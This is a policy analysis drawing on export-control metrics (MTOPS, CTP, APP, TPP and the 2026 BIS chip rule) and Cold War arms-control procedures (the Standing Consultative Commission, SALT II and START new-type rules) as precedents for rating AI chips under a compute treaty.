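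Raising the threshold was easier than replacing the metric, CTP. Replacement took more than five years from the GAO's report of December 2000. The Commerce Department said in 2002 that it needed a change in the law to drop MTOPS, and Defense officials said the government's review of alternatives had no deadline or formal terms of reference. Meanwhile, the President raised the threshold twice more, still in MTOPS, a unit his own officials considered invalid.

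### Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement, which took effect in April 2006, was Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). It counts only 64-bit floating-point operations:

APP = the sum, over all processors, of weight × peak 64-bit speed in TFLOP/s.

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which has instructions that operate on whole rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other kind. The result is in weighted teraflops, or WT. Under the new threshold of 0.75 WT, a computer with ordinary processors could reach 2.5 TFLOP/s before it needed a licence, but one with vector processors could reach only 0.83 TFLOP/s.

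The two weights differ by a factor of three. The government wanted to weight the two kinds of computer differently because CTP had given similar scores to cheap machines and to the specialised vector computers that mattered most for security work. The Bureau based the weights on benchmark results and an analysis of applications, and called 0.3 "a rough approximation" of how the two kinds compared over a representative range of work. This put a measured difference that peak speed didn't show into a formula that anyone could calculate from a specification sheet. A treaty could do the same for memory bandwidth or chip design, but a fixed weight could become inaccurate as machines change.

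The metric was better supported than the threshold. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that a working group of officials and industry representatives compared APP with tests of Defense Department computers and with a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The departments said the results were consistent. But they had not documented why they chose 0.75 WT over the other levels they considered, and the auditors could not reconstruct the decision.

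The new threshold was also much looser. Since 2002 Commerce had licensed 29 computers for countries of concern, with extensive conditions. Under the new threshold, all but one would have been exempt from licensing. The Defense Department replied that many of those machines were or would soon be obsolete. That may be true, but Congress had to assess a new formula and a large relaxation at the same time, which made it hard to tell how much of the change came from better measurement. Treaty negotiators would have the same difficulty if one side proposed a better formula that also raised its allowance.

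For some minor thresholds, officials converted the old figure. They found a chip whose CTP matched the existing threshold, calculated its APP and rounded up. One threshold of 6 MTOPS, roughly the score of an Intel 386 processor from the 1980s, became 0.00001 WT. The result of this method depends on the reference chip, because the ratio between the old and new metrics varies from chip to chip. Suppose a treaty had a cap of one billion TPP calculated from FP16 speeds, and its parties decided to use each chip's highest TPP instead. If they converted the cap using the H100, it would stay at one billion. If they used Nvidia's Rubin, whose highest TPP is 2.2 times its FP16 figure, the cap would be 2.2 billion.

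APP would be nearly useless for rating AI chips. It would rate Rubin slightly lower than the older B200, or at about five times the B200's figure if Nvidia could count the 64-bit speed that Rubin reaches through software. A single B200 would score about 11 WT even with the lower weight, some fifteen times the 2006 threshold for a whole computer. The designers of APP had good reasons to leave out short-number operations, but AI later made those operations the most important ones to measure.

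### Chips built to fit the rules

The first American rule aimed at AI chips, in October 2022, required a licence for China only if a chip exceeded limits on both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections, which it could sell in China without a licence. For work that didn't involve much communication between chips, they were about as good as the originals.

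In October 2023 the government replaced the connection limit with limits on TPP and on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon. The density limit was meant to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by buying many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is far slower at arithmetic than the H100 but has fast memory, so it remains useful for the decode stage of inference. A December 2024 rule extended controls to the high-bandwidth memory that such chips need.

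Designers had made earlier metrics obsolete by accident, while building chips for customers who did not care about export law, but Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 around the published limits. Whenever a formula omits something useful, designers can improve it without raising a chip's rating. A treaty rating would give them a stronger incentive to do so, because a chip that did more work per treaty unit would be valuable to every government near its cap, not only to companies selling to China.

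American regulators came closest to a treaty cap in January 2025, with a rule that gave many countries an allocation of AI chips measured in total TPP. Earlier rules had used TPP mainly to decide whether a chip needed a licence. Adding up TPP across different chips also requires the ratios between their TPP values to be right. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the government announced that it was rescinding the rule, so there is no record of how the allocations would have worked as new chips arrived.

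### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the controls again. Until then the Bureau had presumed that it would refuse licences to export advanced AI chips to China. It now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 *and* a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau's introduction to the rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The table compares them with the limits and with two other Nvidia chips:

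| Chip | TPP | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,800 | 6,000 | yes |
| *Limit* | *21,000* | *6,500* | |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | no |

The MI325X is about 1% under the TPP limit, while the H200 is about a quarter under the limits on both measures. The Bureau appears to have decided which products to allow and then set round-number limits just above the faster one. A TPP limit of 30,000 would have sorted these four chips the same way. The paragraph that sets the licensing policy contains only the numbers, so the limits look like general technical criteria, but the introduction to the regulations strongly suggests which products they were for.

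Fitting limits to particular products may be reasonable, since officials may know much more about what an H200 can do than about what a TPP of 21,000 means for chips in general. But limits fitted to two products give little guidance on how to treat a third. According to the Bureau's summary, the rule partly avoids this problem by relaxing controls only for chips that were already on sale in the United States when it was published. A chip released a month later wouldn't qualify, however slow it was. This keeps out designs like the A800, but a treaty would almost certainly have to cover new chips.

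The bandwidth limit is the first in this series of chip metrics, and it addresses the weakness that the H20 had exposed. The rule can use two measures side by side because a licensing officer needs only a yes or a no for each. Treaty negotiators would have to either set two caps or decide how to weigh bandwidth against arithmetic in a single total. Precision also matters less for a threshold than for a total. If the Bureau had calculated the H200's TPP as 20,000 instead of 15,800, it would have treated the chip in the same way, but in a treaty that error would inflate the count for every H200 a party held by more than a quarter.

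Even the rule's limit on quantity does not require a conversion rate between different chips. An exporter may send China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The limit therefore compares H200s with H200s and does not specify how many H200s equal an MI325X.

The Bureau also requires applicants to state a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and capacity, connection speed and peak power, and to explain any change in the specifications since launch. To check these figures, an independent laboratory must test a sample it chooses from each shipment. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale. This is a stricter standard of evidence than in 2002, when Commerce accepted the industry's word about Itanium servers.

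The rule took effect on the day it was published, without a public comment period, because American law exempts export controls from the usual procedure. The November restrictions followed ten months later, so the same government had loosened its controls on a rival and tightened them again within a year.

### Getting other countries to agree

The United States has never been the only country able to make fast computers, so it has tried to coordinate its thresholds with others. The main forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that agrees on which military and dual-use goods its members should control. It had 33 members in 2002 and 40 by 2006. It decides by consensus, so one member can block a change, but each government issues its own licences and can depart from the common list.

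In 2002, the United States raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS without waiting for consensus, while other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement stayed at 28,000. Without a licence, American companies could then export computers nearly seven times as powerful as their foreign competitors could. State Department officials worried that this would make later agreements harder to reach.

The government took more care with the move to APP. It consulted Japan, which it regarded as the only other producer of such machines, so that Japanese companies could test the formula and confirm that 0.75 WT was accurate for their products too. It proposed the level to the other Wassenaar members in April 2005, they agreed in December, and the American rule followed in April 2006. Going from proposal to law in a year is fairly quick for a group of 40 countries, although the technical work had begun earlier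 and the two main producers already agreed. A later decision took longer to put into effect. According to the official summary in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the members agreed in December 2009 to raise the APP level, but the President did not report the change to Congress until February 2011.

Wassenaar members have struggled to reach consensus on significant additions to their control lists since Russia, a founding member, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several allies have instead adopted similar national controls on items such as quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment. This works as long as the countries that make the equipment have roughly the same goals. China isn't a Wassenaar member and had no vote in any of these decisions.

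Russia had a vote on the new metric in 2005, when the United States still put it in tier 3, so one of the countries the American threshold was aimed at took part in the consensus. But Russia had little reason to object, because the change didn't limit what it could own and made more American computers available to it without a licence.

Metrics would be much harder to revise under a compute treaty, because every new formula would change how many chips each party could keep. When the A800 appeared, the United States could rewrite its export metric within a year and ignore China's objections. If a treaty between them had used the 2022 formula, China, which was buying A800s, could have refused to change it.

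## How did the Standing Consultative Commission settle undefined terms?

For decades, the United States and the Soviet Union had a treaty in which several terms had no agreed definition, and neither government could settle a definition alone. They took such questions to a joint body called the Standing Consultative Commission.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), held from 1969 to 1972, led to an Interim Agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers each side had for long-range nuclear missiles. The ABM Treaty let each side defend two areas against those missiles with a limited number of interceptors, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The treaty banned nationwide defences, which might have made a country less afraid to start a nuclear war.

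### A commission without a judge

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty allowed the two sides to use the Commission to discuss compliance, including ambiguous situations, to agree on procedures for dismantling weapons, and to consider amendments. They used the same body for the Interim Agreement.

Each government appointed one commissioner, with a deputy and advisers. The commissioners met at least twice a year, normally in Geneva, and either could ask for an extra session. Their regulations are nine short paragraphs, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). They make the proceedings private and include no procedure for voting or for taking a dispute to an outside judge. If the two sides disagreed, they could keep talking, drop the matter or leave it to their superiors.

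The commissioners had little discretion. In Washington, officials from several agencies reviewed the intelligence and set out options, and the President decided whether to raise a question. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, gathered from his Soviet counterpart that compliance questions went to the top leaders in Moscow too.

The two sides recorded their agreements in protocols, agreed statements or common understandings. An agreed statement sets out how the parties read a term, without amending the treaty. This could save a lot of time. The American government sent the Commission's first procedures to Congress for information but didn't ask for its approval, because the procedures added no new limits.

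### What counts as dismantling a launcher

Under the Interim Agreement, the Soviet Union could exceed 740 missile launchers on submarines, up to 950, if it dismantled older launchers in exchange. The negotiators hadn't settled what dismantling involved. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), settling this was the Commission's first priority. The commissioners opened their first session on 30 May 1973 and finished the text by the end of their third, in June 1974, after about 24 weeks in session. Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, signed it on 3 July.

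The aim was to leave an old launcher in a state where restoring it would take longer than building a new one. The procedures listed the required actions in detail and set a four-month deadline, which began when the replacement submarine left port for sea trials. Graybeal said the Americans got about 80% of what they had first asked for. The Soviet Union had good reason to agree because it needed the procedures to keep adding submarines.

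In early 1976 the Soviets missed the deadline for dismantling 41 launchers. They admitted this before the Americans could raise it, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed not to send any more replacement submarines on sea trials until they had. The State Department maintained that they kept both promises. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson wrote that American intelligence had found the launchers still there after June and that the Soviets didn't finish until October. The published testimony doesn't show which account is right, because the government deleted parts of the replies.

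Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the procedures, and the only one he knew of. But Raymond McCrory of the CIA said the agency had no evidence that the Soviets ever had more *working* launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed. Because the Commission had agreed on both an aim and a checklist, the Americans could distinguish a delay from an attempt to hide a missile force.

### How big is a "heavy" missile?

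The Interim Agreement also forbade converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but it didn't define "heavy". The Americans wanted to limit missiles by volume, and the Soviets refused. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation therefore declared on its own that it would consider a missile heavy if it was significantly larger than the largest existing light missile, the Soviet SS-11, which had a volume of roughly 70 cubic metres. The Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed.

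The two sides did agree not to increase the dimensions of missile silos significantly. This prevented the Soviets from putting their biggest missile, the SS-9, into an SS-11 silo, but not from developing a missile of intermediate size that would fit. They began testing one, the SS-19, in April 1973.

The Americans raised the SS-19 in the Commission in early 1975, almost two years later. McCrory told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that analysts had needed time to work out the missile's volume, and Graybeal added that officials had disagreed about how to approach the problem. The Commission then stopped discussing the missile because negotiators were already working on a definition for SALT II, the next treaty. Graybeal thought this was right, because a government that negotiates the same point in two places is likely to make concessions for it twice.

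In 1979, the SALT II negotiators finally defined the boundary between light and heavy missiles by launch weight and throw-weight, which is roughly the weight a missile can carry towards its targets. They set the boundary at the SS-19, making it the largest permitted light missile. This let the Soviet Union keep the missile that had caused the dispute while giving the United States a limit on anything bigger.

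Even this definition worried Senator John Glenn. The Americans had stated that they would treat 90,000 kilograms of launch weight and 3,600 kilograms of throw-weight as the limits for their own new light missile. The Soviets had made no such statement, and McCrory confirmed that the figures weren't an official description of the SS-19. Defining a limit by an existing product works well only if everyone agrees on the product's specifications. The MIRI draft is better in this respect because it names the H100 and also gives figures for it.

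Graybeal told the senators that one side's declarations did not bind the other, and that silence did not mean agreement. The same problem could arise from the MIRI draft's unfinished definition of an AI chip. If the parties signed a text that covered chips "designed primarily for AI computations", and Washington then published its own list of such chips, Beijing could disregard the list, as the Soviets had disregarded the American definition of "heavy".

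### What it means to test a radar "in an ABM mode"

Both sides had thousands of ordinary anti-aircraft missiles, and either might have tried to upgrade them to stop nuclear missiles. The ABM Treaty therefore forbade testing such missiles, or their launchers and radars, "in an ABM mode". The treaty left this phrase undefined too. In April 1972 the Americans gave their own interpretation, under which a radar that tracked an incoming test missile might count as tested in that mode, unless it was used for safety or measurement at a test range.

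In 1973 and 1974 the Americans noticed that a radar from the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles. They raised this in early 1975. The Soviets replied that they had tested no air defence radar in an ABM mode, and cited the Americans' own exemption for radars used for range safety or measurement, which the treaty didn't limit. The activity still stopped a short time later.

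The two sides agreed on a definition of "tested in an ABM mode" on 1 November 1978. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI* lists events that count as a test and contains no speeds, ranges or power levels. For example, a radar has been tested in an ABM mode if it has tracked a strategic missile and guided an interceptor towards it, even if the interceptor missed. Early-warning radars are exempt, as are radars built and used only to take measurements. But the parties closed the loophole in the SA-5 case by promising not to use air defence radars to measure strategic missiles at test ranges.

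The parties also provided for technology they couldn't yet define. If either side built interceptors that didn't need a radar to guide them, the Commission would have to discuss how the phrase applied. The parties knew where to take the question, but had no answer to use in the meantime.

Graybeal told the senators that a numerical definition of an ABM test could have invited the other side to "design around the limitations", and that general wording often made it easier to challenge suspicious behaviour. Nvidia's A800 and H20, which were designed to stay within numerical US export limits, support his concern, but a chip rating has to be a number.

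The 1978 statement also settled which test ranges the treaty covered by naming two for each side. Before the treaty was signed, the Americans had given the Soviets a list that left out the Kamchatka Peninsula, and the Soviets had neither confirmed nor corrected it. In 1975 the Americans spotted a new ABM radar on the peninsula. Neither side gave up anything important by accepting the new list. The parties also agreed to notify each other within 30 days of starting certain construction work at any additional range.

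In June 1985 the commissioners signed a further common understanding about using air defence and ABM equipment at the same time. An American official said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* that the texts signed that month clarified some terms but "break no new ground". The understanding applied only while a strategic missile or an ABM interceptor was in flight. In 1988 the Americans were still complaining about the Soviets running air defence and ABM radars together when no such missile or interceptor was in flight.

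### A rating for radars

The ABM Treaty's closest equivalent to a chip rating was its measure for large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. Under an agreed statement from 1972, a radar's *potential* was its average emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. The parties agreed not to deploy phased-array radars with a potential above three million, with some exceptions. A radar emitting 30,000 watts through a 100-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit, as would one with twice the power and half the area.

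Like TPP, the measure multiplies two physical quantities and does not depend on how the owner uses the machine. The exceptions, however, depended partly on the radar's purpose. A radar could exceed the limit if it tracked objects in space or helped to verify treaties, or if it gave early warning of an attack and stood on the edge of the country, facing outward. Radars at permitted ABM sites or test ranges could also exceed the limit.

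From 1983 the two governments argued about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, which would have made it legal at any power. The Americans said it was an early-warning radar built where the treaty didn't allow one. *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the instructions for the treaty's 1988 review, sets out the American case and is reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States. The radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory towards a border 4,600 kilometres away. It also pointed at the horizon, where missiles would appear, which was too low for most work in space. The dispute was about which exception applied, so calculating the radar's potential more accurately wouldn't have helped.

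The Soviets proposed sorting radars into types by their technical parameters. The Americans refused, arguing that comparing individual features visible from outside would give "only ambiguous conclusions" and couldn't clearly separate ABM radars from early-warning ones. They said a radar's role depended on the other systems around it. This is technically reasonable, since both kinds of radar have to detect and track missiles, and an early-warning radar could support a missile defence.

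But the Americans also had their own radars to protect. They were replacing old early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain with phased-array models, which the Soviets said the treaty forbade. The delegation was instructed not to provide any information about PAVE PAWS, a family of American early-warning radars, compare its parameters with those of another American radar, or repeat earlier American offers to exchange radar data. And the case against Krasnoyarsk itself relied partly on individual features, such as the radar's angle. Both the technical problem and American interests probably contributed to the refusal.

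The objection about observing from outside is weaker for chips, because inspectors could buy or borrow an accelerator and run it, while the Americans couldn't take a Soviet radar to a laboratory. The objection about surrounding systems still applies to chips like the Groq 3, which works alongside Rubins. If a treaty gave lower ratings to chips for inference, governments could argue about a chip's purpose for as long as they argued about Krasnoyarsk.

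### Theatre or strategic defence?

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against strategic missiles but not against shorter-range "theatre" missiles, and it did not define the boundary between them. This had become a problem by the 1990s because new theatre defences were improving, and a system built to stop one kind of missile might be able to stop the other. Cerniello (1997), in *SCC Parties Clear Final Hurdle For ABM-TMD 'Demarcation' Accords*, records that the Clinton administration opened talks on a boundary in November 1993. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all took part because the Soviet Union had broken up.

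By October 1996 they had a text for slower interceptors. Russia cancelled its signature at the last minute because it wanted to settle the rules for faster ones first. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on the main principles at a summit in Helsinki in March 1997. The Commission finished the text that August, and the five governments signed on 26 September. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Agreements on ABM & START Treaties* (1997) reproduces the State Department's account of the limits:

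| | Slower systems | Faster systems |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor's speed | up to 3 km/s | above 3 km/s |
| Maximum speed of target missile in tests | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Maximum range of target missile in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Does it comply with the ABM Treaty? | yes, if tests stay within these limits | each party decides for its own systems |

The parties defined a slower interceptor's speed as the highest it had demonstrated in tests, so it could be capable of more. They agreed on how to test faster systems but not on whether those systems complied. Each also declared that it had no plans for land-based or air-based interceptors faster than 5.5 km/s, or sea-based ones faster than 4.5 km/s, but it could change those plans. The parties therefore settled the easy cases and left the hardest question, whether a faster system complied, to the government that owned it. A compute treaty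 would do the same if it let China rate its fastest Huawei chips and the United States its fastest Nvidia ones.

The parties banned space-based theatre interceptors altogether because they saw no practical way to tell them from strategic ones.

The limits never entered into force because not all five governments ratified or approved a linked agreement on which states had inherited the Soviet Union's place in the treaty. Cerniello had warned that the Russian parliament might find the limits too loose and the American Senate too strict. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. If a number needs every legislature's approval, it may never take effect even after a commission has spent years agreeing on it.

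The extra members would also have made later changes harder. New texts would have needed a consensus, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet on Standing Consultative Commission Regulations* (1997). The new rules did include a "silent consent" procedure, though, so that a party that couldn't attend a session wouldn't automatically block a decision.

### Good procedure or good relations?

In September 1979 both American commissioners judged the Commission a success. Robert Buchheim, who had succeeded Graybeal, said it had "worked rather well" and gave much of the credit to privacy. He later wrote that in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviets had stopped or new information had removed the concern. The two men were judging their own work, and Buchheim served an administration that wanted the Senate to approve SALT II. But they had examples to support this, since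 the SA-5 activity had stopped and the Soviets had removed a net covering a test silo. The Americans had made concessions too, nearly halving the size of the shelters they used over missile silos after Soviet complaints and later giving up the shelters altogether.

The Reagan administration thought much less of the Commission. In 1985 Caspar Weinberger, the Defense Secretary, called it "an Orwellian memory hole into which our concerns have been dumped". The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, which quotes him, claims that he ordered the American commissioner to use the Commission only to make accusations. That is a critic's opinion piece, but the 1988 instructions show a similar attitude. The delegation was to avoid technical discussions and keep the review of the treaty to a week. If the Soviets offered a definition of "rapid reload", another disputed term, the Americans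 were not to respond or discuss one of their own. The Americans also wanted to skip the Commission's second session that year.

Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, argues that the Commission was particularly active under Jimmy Carter and that Reagan's first administration heavily played it down. Public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion even harder. The rules of procedure were the same under both presidents, so relations between the governments probably explain much of the change. Yet Weinberger had some reason to be frustrated. Years of talks about the Krasnoyarsk radar had produced nothing, and in 1989, when relations were much better, the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

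Relations between the two sides don't fully explain these outcomes. The Commission failed to settle the SS-19 dispute in 1975, when relations were fairly good, but produced a common understanding in 1985, when they were poor. What each side stood to lose seems to have mattered at least as much. The Soviets needed dismantling procedures to put more submarines to sea, and naming test ranges required almost no concession, but accepting the American definition of "heavy" would have meant giving up a new missile. Revising a chip rating under a cap would usually resemble the SS-19 dispute, because one side would lose by it.

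The commission's procedures made it easier to back down. Buchheim said that the Soviets would tolerate even the word "cheating" in private but reacted badly to it in public. They also liked each side to have about the same number of complaints, and would find something to raise against the Americans if the list became one-sided. Under a compute treaty, a government that challenged the rating of a Huawei chip would probably face a complaint about an Nvidia chip in return.

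## How did SALT II and START decide that a missile was a new type?

A treaty that rates chips by type needs a rule for when a redesigned chip counts as a new type. Missile treaties needed a similar rule because both sides kept improving their missiles. SALT II, signed in 1979, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, each had a numerical test. SALT II mostly banned new types. START, which is the better model for chips, mostly allowed them but required each one to go through a series of steps that ended in an agreed count.

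### The five percent rule

SALT II limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and later to 2,250. It was also meant to slow the development of new missiles. According to the press article *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, the Carter administration first proposed banning new types of intercontinental missile. The Soviets refused, and the two sides agreed on one new type each, which let the United States go ahead with its planned MX.

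The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* reproduces the treaty along with the agreed statements that define its terms. An intercontinental missile was a new type if it differed from those flight-tested by 1 May 1979 in any of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant (liquid or solid) in any stage
- the length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight, by more than 5%.

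Each side was allowed one new type of missile, which needed its own baseline because engineers change a design during testing. The parties set the baseline at the missile's 25th launch or its last launch before deployment, whichever came first. After that, its dimensions and weights could not change by more than 5%. To stop a party from stretching the baseline with a few unusual launches, they also required that the last twelve launches not differ from one another by more than 10%. A compute treaty would need a similar rule, because a chip's announced specifications also change before it ships, as Rubin's memory bandwidth did.

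Some other rules dealt with hidden capacity. If a party had tested one launcher of a type with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted towards a lower cap on multiple-warhead weapons, whatever it contained. For existing types with a single warhead and a device for aiming it, the warhead had to account for at least half the throw-weight. Otherwise a party could have deployed a missile with plenty of spare capacity and added warheads later. A chip with some of its circuits switched off raises the same concern.

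The parties also required visible evidence of what a machine was for, rather than accepting its owner's word. An aeroplane of a heavy bomber type was left out of the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it couldn't do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union was using 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers, and it promised to give them such features within six months of the treaty entering into force. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which is sold for prefill, would fail an equivalent test because it can still do a lot of training work.

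### The SS-25

The Soviets tested two new-looking missiles in the early 1980s. SALT II allowed them only one new type, and in 1984 they named the SS-24 as that type. They called the other, the mobile SS-25, a modernised version of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. The SS-25 was therefore legal only if this description was true.

The Reagan administration concluded that the SS-25 was a new type. In October 1985 Caspar Weinberger confirmed that the Soviets were deploying it and called the deployment an "unquestionable violation" of their assurances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*. The Soviet Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Vladimir Lomeiko, denied any breach, according to the newspaper's *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*.

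Both missiles had three solid-fuel stages, so the dispute was about size and weight. A press article by Gertz (1986) reports the American finding, based on more than 20 flight tests, that the SS-25 was "a completely different missile" carrying 50% more warhead weight than the SS-13. The limit was 5%. For the Soviet claim to hold, the SS-13's real throw-weight would have to be at least 1.5 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.43, times the figure the Americans were using. The answer therefore depended as much on the SS-13's throw-weight as on the SS-25's.

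The two governments had never agreed on the SS-13's launch weight or throw-weight. They had defined throw-weight as the combined weight of the warheads, the devices for aiming and releasing them, and any decoys, but their shared database recorded only how many weapons each side had. Neither side could inspect the other's missiles, so the Americans had to rely on satellites, radar and telemetry, the radio data that a missile transmits about itself during a test.

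These methods weren't accurate enough for a 5% rule. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critique of the treaty, cites reports that American estimates of Soviet missile volumes were uncertain by about 10%. If the old missile's estimate is 10% too low and the new one's is 10% too high, two identical missiles appear to differ by 22%. If the errors are reversed, the estimates miss a real increase of 22%. The Soviets had also been encrypting much more of their telemetry since 1981. The treaty banned encryption only where it impeded verification, and *SALT Shakers* explains that the wording was vague because both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt. A more specific rule would also have revealed what American intelligence could do.

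Even so, errors of this size wouldn't be enough to make the Soviet claim true. If both American errors had exaggerated the increase, a measured increase of 50% would still mean a real one of about 23%. Errors in throw-weight may have been larger than errors in volume, and the administration had political reasons to find violations. In a review for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Pike and Rich (1984) wrote that Senate conservatives had demanded the administration's first report on Soviet cheating as evidence for shelving arms control. The American finding still seems more likely to be right than the Soviet denial, though nobody outside the two governments could check the measurements.

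The United States had signed SALT II but never ratified it. In his December 1985 report, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, President Reagan therefore accused the Soviets of violating a "legal obligation under, or political commitment to" their arms agreements. In 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer be bound by SALT II's limits. START later listed the SS-25 as a separate type, which ended the argument without settling which side had been right.

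### START's test

START's negotiators kept the same features but changed most of the percentage margins. The START percentages are in the US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to the treaty.

| Feature | New type under SALT II | New type under START |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | any change | any change |
| Type of propellant | any change | any change |
| Launch weight | more than 5% | 10% or more |
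| Length | more than 5% | 10% or more, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | more than 5% | 5% or more, for the first stage |
| Throw-weight | more than 5% | increase of 21% or more, if the first stage's length also changes by 5% or more |

The biggest change is in the last row. Throw-weight had been the main issue in the SS-25 dispute, but under START a change in throw-weight could make a missile a new type only if the first stage changed too. A missile with 50% more throw-weight than its predecessor and the same first stage would still be the old type, provided that nothing else had changed enough to make it a new one. Inspectors can measure the length of a first stage directly, but throw-weight has to be worked out from flight tests. START limited throw-weight separately by giving each type an accountable figure based on the most it had carried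 in tests, so a party couldn't increase throw-weight unnoticed.

Classifying a missile as new also had milder consequences under START than under SALT II. Under SALT II, a Soviet missile classified as new could be illegal. START allowed new types with a few exceptions, such as heavy missiles, but the other side got to examine each one and the two sides had to record how many warheads it counted for. A government has less reason to dispute a classification that doesn't ban its missile, though the warhead count could still matter a great deal.

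### From prototype to database

A new missile began as a *prototype*, and its owner had to notify the other side. A type could remain a prototype only while nobody had deployed a launcher for it, it had no warhead count, and its owner had flight-tested no more than 20 of the missiles. A party could therefore take as many years as it liked to develop a missile, but it couldn't keep testing one indefinitely without settling how it would count.

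START required the parties, with some exceptions, to leave flight-test telemetry unencrypted and to exchange recordings of it, which addressed the problem that had made the SS-25 so hard to assess. The negotiators also foresaw that a party might deploy a missile before there was much test data. FAS lists one agreed statement on the throw-weight of new types deployed before their eighth flight test and another on how to verify a new type's length and throw-weight.

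The owner then had to exhibit the missile. The rules in the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 11 to the Inspection Protocol* required the owner to show the other side's inspectors the separate first stage, the assembled missile outside its launch canister, and the canister. If the owner couldn't show the missile assembled, it had to show the stages separately. The same rules covered a new *variant*, a version that an inspector could tell apart from others of its type. Owners also had to exhibit existing missiles, which provided a measured baseline for later comparisons.

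The parties then assigned the new type a warhead count. START defined a warhead as "a unit of account" for its limit of 6,000, so the count didn't have to match what a given missile carried. A new type counted for the largest number of warheads its owner had tested it with. For some new types, including any with a single warhead, the count also had to be at least 40% of the missile's accountable throw-weight divided by the weight of its lightest warhead, rounded down. Suppose a new missile could throw 1,200 kilograms and its owner had tested it with one warhead of 150 kilograms. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 480 kilograms, enough for 3.2 such warheads, so the missile would count for at least three even though its owner had tested it with only one.

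Finally, the parties entered the type and its data in the treaty's database. Adding a type could also affect other rules. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 12 to the Inspection Protocol* bases its size criteria for inspections on named missiles, such as 8.2 metres long and 2.2 metres across for the American Peacekeeper (the later name for the MX), and includes a clause for when a party deploys a new type. The MIRI draft likewise bases its memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes on the H100, and the parties could review that limit whenever they add a new chip to the list.

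START replaced the Standing Consultative Commission with a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, through which the parties could adjust technical details without reopening the treaty. Footnotes in the two annexes cite the new commission's Agreement No. 7, on the rules for exhibitions, and Agreement No. 22, on the size criteria.

The parties also presumed that any bomber with a planform area (roughly, its area seen from above) of more than 310 square metres was a heavy bomber, even if its owner hadn't declared it as one. To avoid this, the owner had to give the Commission information that satisfied the other party that the aircraft had neither the range nor the weapons of a heavy bomber. This put the burden of proof on the government that had the information. A compute treaty could similarly presume that any processor above a certain silicon area was an AI chip until its maker's government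 showed otherwise, though a hostile government on the other side could refuse to be satisfied.

### New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that the parties counted the actual warheads on each missile instead of attributing the same number to every missile of a type, though each bomber still counted as one warhead. This was more accurate, but inspectors had to be able to check individual missiles.

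A new *type* was still a missile, though different from earlier ones. The treaty also had a clause for new *kinds* of strategic weapon, which might not fit any existing category. If one party thought the other was developing one, it could raise the question in the treaty's commission. The ABM Treaty handled future interceptors in much the same way.

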